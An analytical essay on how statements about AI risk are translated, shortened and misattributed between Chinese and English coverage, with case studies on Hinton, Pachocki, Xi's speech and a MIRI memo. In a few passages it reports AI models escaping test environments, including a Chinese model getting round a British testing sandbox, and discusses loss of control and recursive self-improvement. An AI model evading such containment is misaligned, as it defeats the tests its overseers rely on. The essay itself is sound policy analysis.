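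On 7 October 2026 the account Web3天空之城 posted a video on Sina with the headline 辛顿：AI仅剩一两年失控？ ("Hinton: only one or two years until AI is out of control?"). The account included no article and named no interview. The source is probably Hinton's appearance on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* the day before.

Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) ("Hinton's latest interview") came out two days later and explains the phrase differently. The writer notes that the phrase could easily become a headline, and that Hinton meant the time left to prepare. If models keep improving quickly and do more of the work of building their successors, governments and companies may have only a year or two to set up rules, safety tests and ways of isolating models.

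Huxiu's account is a Chinese paraphrase, so it does not show Hinton's exact words, but it is consistent with what he had said in September. Anadolu Ajansı, citing NBC, reported in Turkish in *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı* that Hinton told members of the US Congress that perhaps only a year was left to put safeguards in place before people lost control completely. He added that AI would get out of control unless people did something.

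Hinton gave a deadline for action, but the Sina headline turned it into a possible date for the disaster, softened only by a question mark. A deadline for action does not predict that disaster will come on that date, because people may act in time or be lucky. Readers who remember the headline may decide in 2028 that Hinton was wrong, even if governments used the time well.

The same change occurs outside Chinese-language coverage, because headline writers in any language have little room for a conditional. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, for example, summarised the September briefing as a warning that AI could bypass human control within a year.

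Huxiu's own page has a different problem, an ambiguity in the Chinese grammar. Its title includes AI不会停下 ("AI will not stop"), a prediction, but its introductory summary has AI不能停下, which can mean "AI cannot stop" or "AI must not stop". In the article, Hinton says that a complete halt is unrealistic and that people should not refuse to use AI because of its risks. He also gives Amodei's plan for pacing frontier development an A, and in September he had told Congress that people needed to slow down. A reader who took the summary to mean "must not stop" would think Hinton opposes the policy he supports.

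### Pachocki's essay, line by line

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) is a better test because anyone can compare the Chinese versions with the English text. In the essay, dated 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki predicts that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement (RSI), and calls for voluntary slowdowns and compulsory safety standards.

Chinese outlets responded within hours. AI Era published the most dramatic retelling, *RSI真的来了！OpenAI首席科学家：我们已造出异星心智* ("RSI is really here! OpenAI's chief scientist: we have built an alien mind"), whose headline ended by calling on all humanity to brake. Yicai ran a one-paragraph brief, *OpenAI首席科学家称AI或很快迈入自我进化阶段* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist says AI may soon enter a stage of self-evolution"). The portal Phoenix carried a more excited report, *OpenAI首席科学家Pachocki警告AI即将自我进化* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief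 scientist Pachocki warns that AI is about to evolve by itself"). Guancha followed on 10 September with a long explanatory article, *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm").

| Pachocki's English | Chinese version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| On training runs: "we are sometimes surprised by their results" | AI Era: 我们时常被结果震慑, "we are often awed by the results" | Sharpened, inside quotation marks |
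| Progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip" progress in intelligence | AI Era: intelligence is "irreversibly crushing" (不可逆地碾压) goodness | A possibility becomes a fact |
| Mathematics is not a priority, because of the urgency of "RSI and automated alignment research" | AI Era: OpenAI held back only to save computing power for automated alignment | RSI dropped |
| Future systems will "increasingly drive their own development" | Yicai: models will soon improve themselves "without human intervention" (没有人类干预) | A matter of degree becomes full autonomy |
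| "I expect and hope for voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace" | Yicai: 我预计并希望……自愿放缓开发将成为普遍现象 | Kept |
| The same sentence | Phoenix: laboratories will be "forced" (被迫) to slow down voluntarily | Sharpened into a contradiction |
| The need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness" | Guancha: no equivalent | Dropped |

AI Era's Chinese version makes the danger sound worse and OpenAI sound more responsible. The most important change is about mathematics. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but put recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research first. AI Era wrote that OpenAI stopped just short of another leap in mathematics purely for the sake of alignment, which makes a decision that was partly about automating AI research sooner look like self-restraint.

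AI Era used quotation marks, though the words inside them were not always accurate. Phoenix's copy of the article (2026) has no quotation marks, so the altered sentence about training runs, with its "we" and "our", appears within AI Era's own prose. Readers have to work out who is speaking.

A journalist writing in English probably added the words "without human intervention", which Chinese translators could have passed on while translating accurately. Pachocki wants to "keep people in the loop" and never describes RSI as a process without them. Yet Yicai, Phoenix and a Wall Street News report all describe it that way, using much the same quotations. Phoenix credits Bloomberg. TMTPost's *OpenAI首席科学家称AI或很快迈入自我进化阶段* matches Yicai's brief word for word and credits only unnamed "reports". The phrase would be a fair summary of the strict definition of RSI, but these reports present it as Pachocki's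 forecast.

Another Phoenix report, *OpenAI首席科学家警告：AI公司应放慢开发步伐* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist warns: AI companies should slow down"), relies on Business Insider and is much calmer. It includes Pachocki's proposal that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce the safety standards, and his view that greatly accelerating AI research in the short term would be the wrong collective choice. But it describes a growing number of models as already recursively self-improving, while Pachocki was writing about where current development is leading.

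Guancha changed Pachocki's argument by reordering it. Pachocki first explains why laboratories might need to train smarter models quickly as a defence against other AI, then warns against using this as an excuse to race ahead, and ends by calling for slowdowns and international coordination. Guancha places the closing appeal in the first half of the essay and the case for defence in the second, and calls the change of tone deeply ironic. In this order, Pachocki seems to call for a slowdown and then withdraw the call. Guancha also accuses the industry of using defence to justify racing ahead, but doesn't tell readers that Pachocki had warned against this. In English, Willison (2026) quoted the passage with the warning included.

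A hostile Chinese critic was more accurate on this point. *OpenAI首席科学家Pachocki称AI是长出来的* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki says AI is grown"), which Huxiu republished from the WeChat account 底线思维, rejects the essay as a brake on China. But it mentions the warning about recklessness before dismissing it as a patch on a contradictory argument. The critic had a full Chinese translation, published the day before, and had a reason to get the text right in order to refute it.

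Guancha's account of the essay also makes it unclear who said what. It includes the 3.1-to-1 ratio of agent to human working time at OpenAI, which does not appear in Pachocki's text. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published a separate text that weekend on how it uses AI in research, and the number probably comes from there. Guancha credits OpenAI's internal data, but readers would naturally assume that Pachocki cited it. Pachocki observed that a few people with a large computer could soon do the work of thousands of experts, and Guancha repeats this in its closing reflections as if it were its own observation.

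### Scientists in machine-written articles

On 6 December 2026 Sina Finance carried a short explainer on whether superintelligence would threaten human survival. According to a note at the end, AI generated the text from public information. The explainer attributes views to two Chinese scientists but cites no speech, paper or interview for either.

One is Zeng Yi, whom the explainer places at Renmin University's school of AI. Zeng's better-known post is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the text doesn't show whether the Renmin post is new, additional or a mistake. According to the explainer, Zeng's research mentions that current AI has no real understanding and works fundamentally differently from human intelligence. The explainer's next sentence describes the risk from superintelligence as distant and potential, though not something to ignore.

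According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, Zeng said at a panel hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders in April that current systems already pose catastrophic risks because people overestimate what AI understands. Zeng drew almost the opposite lesson here from the same premise. The two statements don't strictly conflict, because one is about superintelligence and the other is about current AI. But a reader of the explainer would probably conclude that Zeng thinks the danger is far off.

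The other scientist is Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. The explainer credits him with the familiar argument that an agent can resist people without being conscious if its goal outweighs its constraints. Fang may well have made this argument, but the explainer contains no evidence that he did. Anyone who quotes it as his view is relying on a machine's summary of an unknown source.

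The same explainer names one document that readers can look up, a report on frontier AI safety from the 2026 World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. The report recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and keeping the means to shut a system down. The lines about Zeng and Fang are useful only as leads until someone finds the originals.

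## How are Chinese statements mistranslated or misattributed in English?

English-language writers often make Chinese statements about AI sound more definite or official than they were. They may translate a word that has two meanings as if it had one, or report a scientist's opinion as the view of "China". Others make the opposite mistake and conclude that nobody in China discusses the risk. The Chinese government's own translators also introduce some changes, because they too have to choose between meanings.

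### The wrong sense of a word

Xi's July speech is easy to check because the Yunnan provincial foreign affairs office printed the Chinese and official English versions together, paragraph by paragraph, as Xi (2026), *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*. In Chinese, Xi says that China 始终坚持发展和安全并重, "always gives equal weight to development and 安全". In the official English, China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The translators included both senses of 安全, safety and security, but left out the equal weight given to development. A journalist who copies the official English exactly will therefore make Xi sound more cautious than he was.

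Xi also asks in the speech 安全如何保障 when algorithms take part in decisions. The official translators wrote "How to ensure security". The newsletter Sinocism published a translation by Anthropic's Claude with human editing, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which has "how is safety to be guaranteed". Both translations are defensible, but a researcher who searched for "safety" would find the question only in the Sinocism version.

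The term 通用人工智能, which can mean AGI or general-purpose AI, has caused more translation problems. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to its development, an innovative ecosystem and the prevention of risks. GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* described this as promoting "general artificial intelligence systems". South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* opened with the leaders' concerns about the risks of AGI. The Politburo mentioned risks without specifying them or describing AGI as their source.

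Corrections can also be wrong. In 2026 a user of the forum LessWrong posted *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, about a clause that calls for exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. A commenter replied that the term had been in Chinese plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" was a better translation. The user accepted this. But the commenter relied on an article about the 2017 plan, and the wording of the new plan fits "AGI" better. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) also interprets it that way. The headline's bigger problem was "declares AGI development", which overstates a commitment to explore possible paths.

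Specialists at Georgetown's CSET disagree about whether to translate the Chinese term as "general purpose AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In a translator's note, CSET prefers "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean broadly capable AI rather than a system that resembles human cognition. But CSET's William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang told Kuo in *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence* that their team had studied thousands of Chinese documents and found the two terms used interchangeably. They trace the Chinese term to Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as AGI. Chinese authors often put "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese term, which makes the intended meaning clear in those texts.

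Neither translation shows how much China's leadership wants AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the leadership wants it a great deal. Congressional testimony published as Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that achieving AGI is not the policymakers' goal. To judge which is right, a reader would need to know about budgets and projects as well as official statements.

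### Who is speaking?

The 2023 Politburo statement is another case, in which a meeting's words were attributed to one person. Irene and Westgarth reported in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, an issue of the ChinaTalk newsletter, that "AGI" had apparently entered a statement attributed to Xi himself for the first time. In the translation printed there, however, the speaker is "the conference". Xi chaired the meeting and presumably approved the statement, but the readout does not record that he used the phrase.

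The same item concludes that Chinese officials had embraced the term "wholesale". Its other evidence is an op-ed in the prosecutors' newspaper, an innovation park in Beijing and a Hangzhou district's promotional article about a start-up founder. These show the term was circulating among officials and in official publications, but a district's promotional article is not proof of national policy.

Writers can also make a local document seem to have Xi's backing. Jamestown mentions in one sentence that Shanghai had classified subfields of AGI and that Xi had urged the Politburo to "win the advantage" in AI. Both claims may be accurate, but Xi was speaking about AI in general. In DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 Politburo session, Helen Toner of CSET pointed out that the readout did not mention AGI. Jamestown's sentence is therefore better evidence that Shanghai had a policy on AGI than that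 Xi did.

Names cause simpler mistakes. China's premier and the military lawyer who defined "loss of control" for Tsinghua University are both named Li Qiang, so a search for "Li Qiang" and "loss of control" could easily make the lawyer's definition look like government policy. Wen Ping (文平), the byline on a July 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, is a pen name for commentaries. So is Huan Yu Ping (2026), whose commentary appeared in *People's Daily* three days before Xi's speech. *Ping* sounds the same as 评, "comment". Introducing Wen Ping as "a Chinese expert" probably attributes the essay to someone who doesn't exist.

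### How three different texts become "China says"

Headline writers need a short subject, so they may write "China" when the source is a scientist whom a Party newspaper interviewed. This can mislead even though the Party owns the newspaper, because Party outlets publish interviews, signed opinion, pen-name commentary and leaders' speeches, and their editors do not give these equal weight.

Zeng Yi's interview on superintelligence, for example, gives a scientist's view, at the request of a *People's Daily* commentator. Jin's English version in China Daily carries a disclaimer that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily". Zhong Yan's July commentary on the OpenAI accident has a byline and appeared on the *Qiushi* website, which publishes far more than the printed journal does. Qing Yuan's November warning carries more authority because it appeared in the printed journal,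 but it is still not a decision by the leadership.

Even in the journal, authors differ in standing. In May 2026 it printed an article by Yu Xiaohui and identified Yu as president of the state think tank CAICT. When an article appears under a pen name, readers cannot look up the author's employer.

| Text | Accurate attribution | What "China says" would add |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi's interview | A scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in a Party newspaper | Government support for delay |
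| Zhong Yan's commentary | A signed commentary on the *Qiushi* website | Endorsement by the journal and the Party |
| Yu Xiaohui's article | The head of a state think tank, in *Qiushi* | A decision by the leadership |
| Qing Yuan's article | An article in *Qiushi*, probably under a pen name | An official finding that AI is escaping control |

These labels matter because the texts disagree. Zeng would rather go slowly with superintelligence, while Zhong Yan says that refusing to develop AI is no answer. If reports attributed both views to "China", the country would seem to have changed its mind between February and July, when the only change might be which article a foreign reporter had found.

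### MIRI's memo, April to October 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compiled *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) to show that the Chinese government and prominent figures want to coordinate on AI. The memo is a useful case because MIRI revised it twice within six months. The April, July and October versions all name the speakers and have footnotes, so readers can check the statements.

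| Matter | April | July | October | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi on control | Before the speech | Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", then a quotation | Xi "warned", then the same quotation | Xi called for better measures to forestall loss of control |
| Event | Before the speech | "World AI Forum" | "World AI Forum" | World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance |
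| 2024 Third Plenum | *The Economist* on Xi and the "doomers" | Removed | Removed | A call for AI safety supervision, with no list of dangers |
| TC260's Framework 3.0 | Before publication | Before publication | Quoted, with TC260 named | Published in September 2026 |

The main text of MIRI's October revision still calls the conference the "2026 World AI Forum", although the footnotes in both later versions give the correct name. The mistake is small, but someone who searches for the wrong name may not find Xi's speech.

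The gloss about AI escaping is more important. Xi spoke of 防范失控的措施, "measures to forestall loss of control". People rarely take measures against something they consider impossible, so MIRI had grounds for calling this a warning. But "escape" suggests that the AI acts to get away, while the Chinese phrase doesn't specify how people would lose control. MIRI had answered a question that China specialists still leave open. In October it dropped the gloss but kept Xi's words.

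MIRI's quotation joins the start of one sentence to the end of the next, which makes the speed of AI the reason for measures against loss of control. In the official English, Xi first says that because AI is advancing at a staggering speed, its development must be "for the positive, for good and for humanity". The next sentence calls for precise and effective oversight and, at the end, for measures against loss of control.

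The Chinese original supports MIRI's shortened quotation, even though it looks like a distortion. Xi used the construction 越是……越要, "the more … the more", and applied it to three things. The faster AI advances, the more correctly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. On this point the shortened quotation is closer to the Chinese than the full official translation is. But it omits the clauses that come before loss of control. One of these, about regulating to the right degree, could also be a caution against regulating too much.

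MIRI also quotes Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. It leaves out the next sentence, in which Xi asks countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Xi names no country, but Chinese officials often make this complaint about American technology restrictions. The omission does not change the meaning of the quoted words, but it gives an incomplete picture of China's willingness to coordinate.

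MIRI attributes the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative to the foreign ministry, which published it, but Xi said in Shanghai that he had proposed it. The attribution makes the initiative seem less authoritative than it is. MIRI quotes the initiative on governance technology and on a United Nations institution, but omits its demand that AI stay under human control. Sheehan found that demand both in the initiative and in ethical norms that an expert committee of the science ministry issued in September 2021. Human control was therefore an old theme by July 2026, while Xi's public reference to loss of control was newer.

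The April version had relied on *The Economist* for Xi's views, quoting its conclusion from the 2024 Third Plenum that he "takes the doomers' concerns seriously". The plenum's decision was a collective document of the Central Committee. *The Economist* was right that AI appeared alongside natural disasters and biological hazards, but the clause does not mention human extinction. MIRI removed the item in July, when it could quote Xi directly.

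MIRI's entries on the United Nations clearly distinguish the speakers. China's ambassador told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people needed a stop button. Zeng Yi, who also briefed the council, spoke of the risk of human extinction from AI. A reporter who combined the two statements could write that China had warned the Security Council of extinction, although only the ambassador was speaking for the government.

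In the October version, MIRI also changed the founding date of the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, from June to February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described the new body in June. MIRI cites this paper for the association's leadership, so it may originally have mistaken the paper's date for the founding date. MIRI did not adjust the rest of the paragraph, which still places a warning from late June 2025 "not long after" the founding.

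### "No parallel conversation"

The opposite error, assuming that China has no debate about AI risk, has appeared in testimony to the US Congress. In June 2025 Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, told a House committee of his "suspicion" that "there is no parallel conversation going on in the PRC about all the risks". He was less worried that American AI might be dangerous than that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" and go too slowly. Logogram, which quotes the testimony, calls the assumption "quite silly" and associates it with people who don't read Chinese.

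The evidence goes against Mahnken's claim. By then, Chinese scientists had published on catastrophic AI for at least four years, and a national standards committee had included loss of control in its safety framework. He could still have been right in the narrower sense that the Chinese conversation was not parallel, since it had less open criticism of government and companies.

Part of the mistake comes from reading too much into what official documents omit. ChinaTalk describes Politburo study sessions as two-hour meetings on a topic the general secretary considers a priority, and outsiders see only a summary. Toner noticed that the April 2025 summary didn't mention superintelligence, large language models, reasoning models or agents. The omission of superintelligence is poor evidence that Politburo members had never discussed it, since the same reasoning would imply that they had never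 heard of ChatGPT-style systems.

Comparing different groups of people has a similar effect. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* contrasts American "officials and researchers", who "obsess over" safety and alignment, with Chinese policymakers, who care more about adoption. The second group doesn't include Chinese researchers. Comparing them with American policymakers might make China look like the more anxious country.

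### "Words for foreigners"

Other sceptics accept that Chinese scientists talk about AI risk but think they do so to please foreigners. They argue that scientists who publish abroad learn which phrases foreign colleagues want to hear, and that officials repeat such phrases at summits without meaning to act on them.

Sheehan points out that the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, put no new requirements on its signatories. China had another reason to sign, because it feared being excluded from international rule-making. In DigiChina's forum on the July speech, Xiaomeng Lu noted that leaders also have a commercial motive for showing concern, since it may help Chinese models win foreign markets. According to Logogram, some experts comment mainly to join a supposed global class of farsighted scientists, and this is more likely when their interest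 is recent and they have contributed little.

MIRI's choice of evidence makes the charge look stronger than it is. Only one of the 13 entries in the October memo, TC260's framework, was clearly written for use inside China. Most of the others are speeches to international audiences, diplomatic texts, or statements that Chinese experts made to foreigners. Even a sceptic who accepts every quotation could still ask what these people say within China.

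Domestic documents are better evidence on that question. Gao Wen's paper on an intelligence explosion and the science ministry's norms both date from 2021, before ChatGPT and before any AI safety summit that China might have wanted to join. The phrase about keeping AI under human control was in the ministry's norms two years before Xi included it in an international initiative. In this case the wording moved from a domestic text to a diplomatic one, the reverse of what the sceptics describe.

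Chinese scientists also disagree with one another, which suggests they aren't following a script for foreigners. At the 2024 World AI Conference, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory argued at the same event that research should urgently shift towards safety. Many of the warnings that Logogram collected were speeches to Chinese audiences, so their main effect was on opinion in China.

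Chinese scientists do borrow ideas from abroad, but this shows little about their sincerity. Zhou introduced his 45-degree line for safety and capability soon after METR, an American research group that evaluates AI, published a similar graph, and Logogram suspects that METR influenced him. But scientists everywhere borrow good diagrams from colleagues, and Zhou's laboratory does substantial safety research of its own. The charge of insincerity fits some diplomatic statements, and perhaps some experts who took up the subject late, but not Chinese scientists as a group.

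### The translators and their limits

A few projects prevent many of these errors. DigiChina, based at Stanford University, publishes full translations and asks several specialists to interpret the same text. It also corrects its translations openly. In 2018 it changed "Next Generation" to "New Generation" in the title of its *Full Translation* (2017) of China's AI plan, explained the change in a dated note and kept the old version available.

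CSET documents its translations especially well. Its version of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) includes the Chinese title, a link to the original, an archived copy, the translation date and the translator's name, Ben Murphy. The archived copy would let readers check the English against the Chinese even if Xinhua changed or removed its page.

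ChinaTalk explains the setting of a statement, such as what a study session is, and Concordia AI identifies what kind of person is speaking. For example, *AI Safety in China #23* attributes a warning about loss of control to an expert from a national security think tank rather than to "Beijing". At Carnegie, Sheehan prints the official English translation of the Third Plenum clause beside a more direct one.

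Murphy works on both CSET's translations and its glossary, which keeps them consistent. But because so few people translate these texts, ten papers that use the same English word may all be repeating one person's decision. Translators also choose which texts to translate. Concordia AI looks for texts about safety because that is its purpose, so someone who read only its newsletter would overestimate how much of China's AI debate is about safety.

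Paywalls create another problem because most people see only the opening of a specialist's note. The free part of Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) says Xi's tone has shifted from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Despite the quotation marks, both phrases are Trivium's wording. Xi said on 8 July that the "double-edged sword" effect of AI and other frontier technologies was increasingly evident. Trivium also quotes "double-edged sword", but "is going wrong" conveys only the harms, while Xi's phrase covers the benefits as well.

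Machine translation fills some gaps. Sinocism used Claude to produce *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* in Chinese and English, a job that would take a human translator weeks. Raw machine output is less reliable. On the day of Xi's speech, the trading platform Webull (2026) published a report in which Xi spoke of "100 years of changes in the world". The official English is "major changes unseen in a century", which describes the present, not the past hundred years. The same report mentions a tide "inspiring Xinlan", which readers can at least recognize as an error. A fluent mistranslation of 安全 or 失控 would be much harder to notice, so Sinocism's bilingual layout is valuable even when the translation is good.

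### How to check a Chinese quotation

1. Find the full Chinese text from the body that issued it or a newspaper that printed it, and save a copy. People's Daily (2026) printed Xi's whole speech in its overseas edition the next day.
2. Write down the speaker's name in Chinese characters, the speaker's post, the outlet and the date. Check whether the byline is a pen name and whether the text appeared in a printed journal or only on its website.
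3. Restore anything an ellipsis removed, then read the sentences before and after the quotation.
4. Compare two translations of the words that carry the claim. If they differ, keep the Chinese word beside the English.
5. Separate the speaker's words from the reporter's, including verbs such as "warned".
6. Look for an earlier use of the phrase, and note whether its audience was Chinese or foreign.
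7. Name the actual speaker. Write "China says" only for someone who speaks for the state.

With these steps, MIRI's July entry might have read: "At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi Jinping said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve measures against loss of control (失控)."

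## Where do the Chinese and English debates differ, and why?

On 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI again called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and disclosed that their companies had already delayed some of their work. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) ("Two AI giants call on the same day for slower AI development") reported the news neutrally the next morning. Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving over 100 more staff to safety work. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its strongest model in September.

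On 2 December, senior Chinese scientists at a forum in Hong Kong rejected US calls to slow frontier AI research. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026). *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which retells a South China Morning Post report, describes the speakers' positions in more detail. Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, wanted evidence and the market to set the pace. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set. This is a problem for Gao's exception, because such a system has to be recognised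 before anyone can restrict it.

US President Donald Trump is closer to Gao than to Anthropic on whether to slow AI down. In September he blamed exaggerated fears on "very negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). The disagreement over slowing down therefore exists within each country as well as between them.

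### Seven points of comparison

The last column of the table is a judgement, because nobody has counted opinions on all these points in both languages.

| Question | Range in Chinese | Range in English | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is AI? | An instrument of production without a mind (Yang Jianlei); a life-like entity with its own consciousness (Zeng Yi) | An "alien mind" (Pachocki); a machine onto which people project human behaviour (LeCun) | Party theory backs the tool view; English has no official doctrine |
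| Which harm comes first? | Deepfakes and unrest (Chen Yixin); lost skills and judgement (Wang Xiaowei); human extinction (Zeng) | Human extinction (Coxon); job losses and disinformation | Chinese security officials start from social stability, many American laboratory staff from loss of control |
| Who is to blame? | American companies and lax American rules (Zhong Yan); any advanced country that develops AI recklessly (Zeng) | AI companies; the race between them; China | Each side counts the other among the causes |
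| Should development slow down? | Yes, until there is a basis for safety (Zeng); no (Gao) | Yes (Amodei, Altman); no (Trump) | Company heads make the case in English, a few scientists in Chinese |
| What do open models do to risk? | They help defenders (Meng Fanzhe) and stop a few firms from controlling AI (Liu Shengyu); every major change should need approval (*Economic Observer*) | Nobody can recall them once released; start-ups need them | Chinese writers more often treat openness as a safeguard |
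| Who should hold control? | The state; the United Nations; everyone, through open access (Liu) | Democracies (Amodei); outside auditors (Pachocki); the companies (House Speaker Mike Johnson) | Chinese officials want an equal say for all countries; Amodei wants democracies to lead |
| How soon could superintelligence come? | Self-evolution in one to two years (Luo Fuli); even AGI is distant (Gao, in 2024) | Transformative AI by 2028 (Anthropic); the loop may never close (sceptics) | Prominent English-language speakers more often give early dates |

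Thorbecke (2026), in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, notes that State Security Minister Chen Yixin's September essay does not mention extinction. Chen's first concern is social stability, which deepfakes and influence operations could damage, and the second is cyberattacks. Thorbecke gives a example of such an attack from the same month, when Calif, a small Californian security company, showed that it could use AI tools to build an attack that took over a WeChat account within seconds, while the victim saw only an incoming call from a contact. Tencent fixed the flaw, but more than a billion people use WeChat, many of them for payments and business, so a minister could reasonably prioritise this kind of danger.

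Part of this contrast comes from comparing a Chinese minister with American engineers. According to Asterisk, ordinary Americans fear job losses most and also worry about disinformation and AI companions. These concerns overlap more with Chen's than with those of Anthropic's researchers.

Opinion on open models matches commercial position. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American ones, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). As Meng wrote, openness helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack. But Kimi K3, the Chinese model that got round a British testing sandbox, is also free to download. If a later version turned out to be dangerous, its developer, Moonshot AI, could not withdraw the copies already downloaded.

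### The 2024 comparison of expert statements

In 2024, Wasil and Durgin compared public statements about extreme AI risk by Chinese and American experts and officials. They first searched for 通用人工智能 (AGI), which led them to other terms, including 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment). They searched in simplified characters to find mainland sources, and gave priority to officials and to senior academics who advise them. Durgin translated statements that had no English version. For the United States, they focused on policymakers and congressional testimony.

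They found concern about AGI, intelligence explosions and loss of control in both countries. Among their Chinese examples, Gao and colleagues warn about an intelligence explosion, and Fang Binxing warns about AI that harms people to defend its "right to survive". Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua compared AI to uranium and radium, which people might have been better off not discovering. US Congressman Don Beyer said that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. None of the American statements they quote mentions an intelligence explosion, so their evidence of that concern is stronger for China.

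The main reported difference was about political content. Chinese standards treated text that might subvert the state as an AI security risk. Chinese diplomats also asked for equal access to the technology, while the Americans wanted to work with "like-minded" countries. The United States had set up an AI safety institute, but China had none and had not joined the international network of such institutes.

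The study established that these views existed among influential people in both countries, which was useful when many Americans doubted it, but it cannot show how common any of them were. Wasil and Durgin looked for people who acknowledged extreme risks and left out arguments about how likely those risks were, so sceptics were unlikely to appear. They describe their method as subjective and not comprehensive.

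*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), a larger comparison of over 40 policy and company documents, finds that shared terms can conceal different attitudes. American documents are fairly optimistic about methods for explaining how a model reaches its answers, while Chinese ones more often treat opacity as a problem inherent in AI. According to the summary in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the practical gap was in testing: American laboratories defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has since moved closer to American and British methods.

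Much of the 2024 picture is out of date. China now has a counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, and Xi has spoken publicly about preventing loss of control. Models from both countries have escaped test environments. In 2024 Wasil and Durgin wrote that most Chinese models lagged "quite a bit" behind, but by 2026 the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models was 2.7%, according to Stanford University's AI Index, cited in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026). The two sides now argue less about whether AI could escape control and more about what to do about it.

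Gao's own position reflects this change. He warned of an intelligence explosion in 2021 but now puts development first. He may still see the same danger, since he would restrict a machine that can alter its own objectives, which is much like the one he warned about in his paper. He disagrees with Amodei about AI that cannot yet do this.

### Do Chinese laboratories trail too far behind to worry?

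Five explanations for these differences are common, and each fits some rows of the table better than others. The simplest is that Chinese developers have not yet built anything frightening. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley 2026) says that recursive self-improvement does not appear imminent in China, so Beijing can tell Americans to slow their own AI development. If this is the reason, concern should rise as Chinese models improve.

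Chinese concern about AI risk has grown to some extent as Chinese models have caught up. TC260's warnings became more specific over the same years, and Xiaomeng Lu attributed Xi's new emphasis on safety to the models' progress. Huawei's Eric Xu has also suggested that China may be too far behind to feel the risks. But Gao's paper came out in 2021, when Chinese models were much weaker, and resistance to slowing down has not faded as the gap has closed.

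Chinese commentators also use the gap in two ways that seem to conflict. The *Global Times* cites the 2.7% figure to explain why Americans are nervous, while others say China is too far behind to need a slowdown. Both could be true if Chinese models score well on tests but do less of their own laboratories' research than American models do. MiniMax's report that AI generates 80% of its new code suggests that this second gap may be closing too. The lag helps explain why Chinese officials took up the subject late, but it poorly explains why they oppose a slowdown now.

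### Constrained speech

Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the Chinese debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". If so, we would expect gaps in discussion of the Party, its policies and organised protest, but there might not be any in discussion of dangerous AI systems.

AI Frontiers found that when Chinese editors cut American essays for translation, they mostly removed mentions of the Communist Party and kept the warnings about AI. AI workers are also much less free to organise in China than in the US. According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. Engineers who organised a similar petition to Beijing would take a much greater personal risk.

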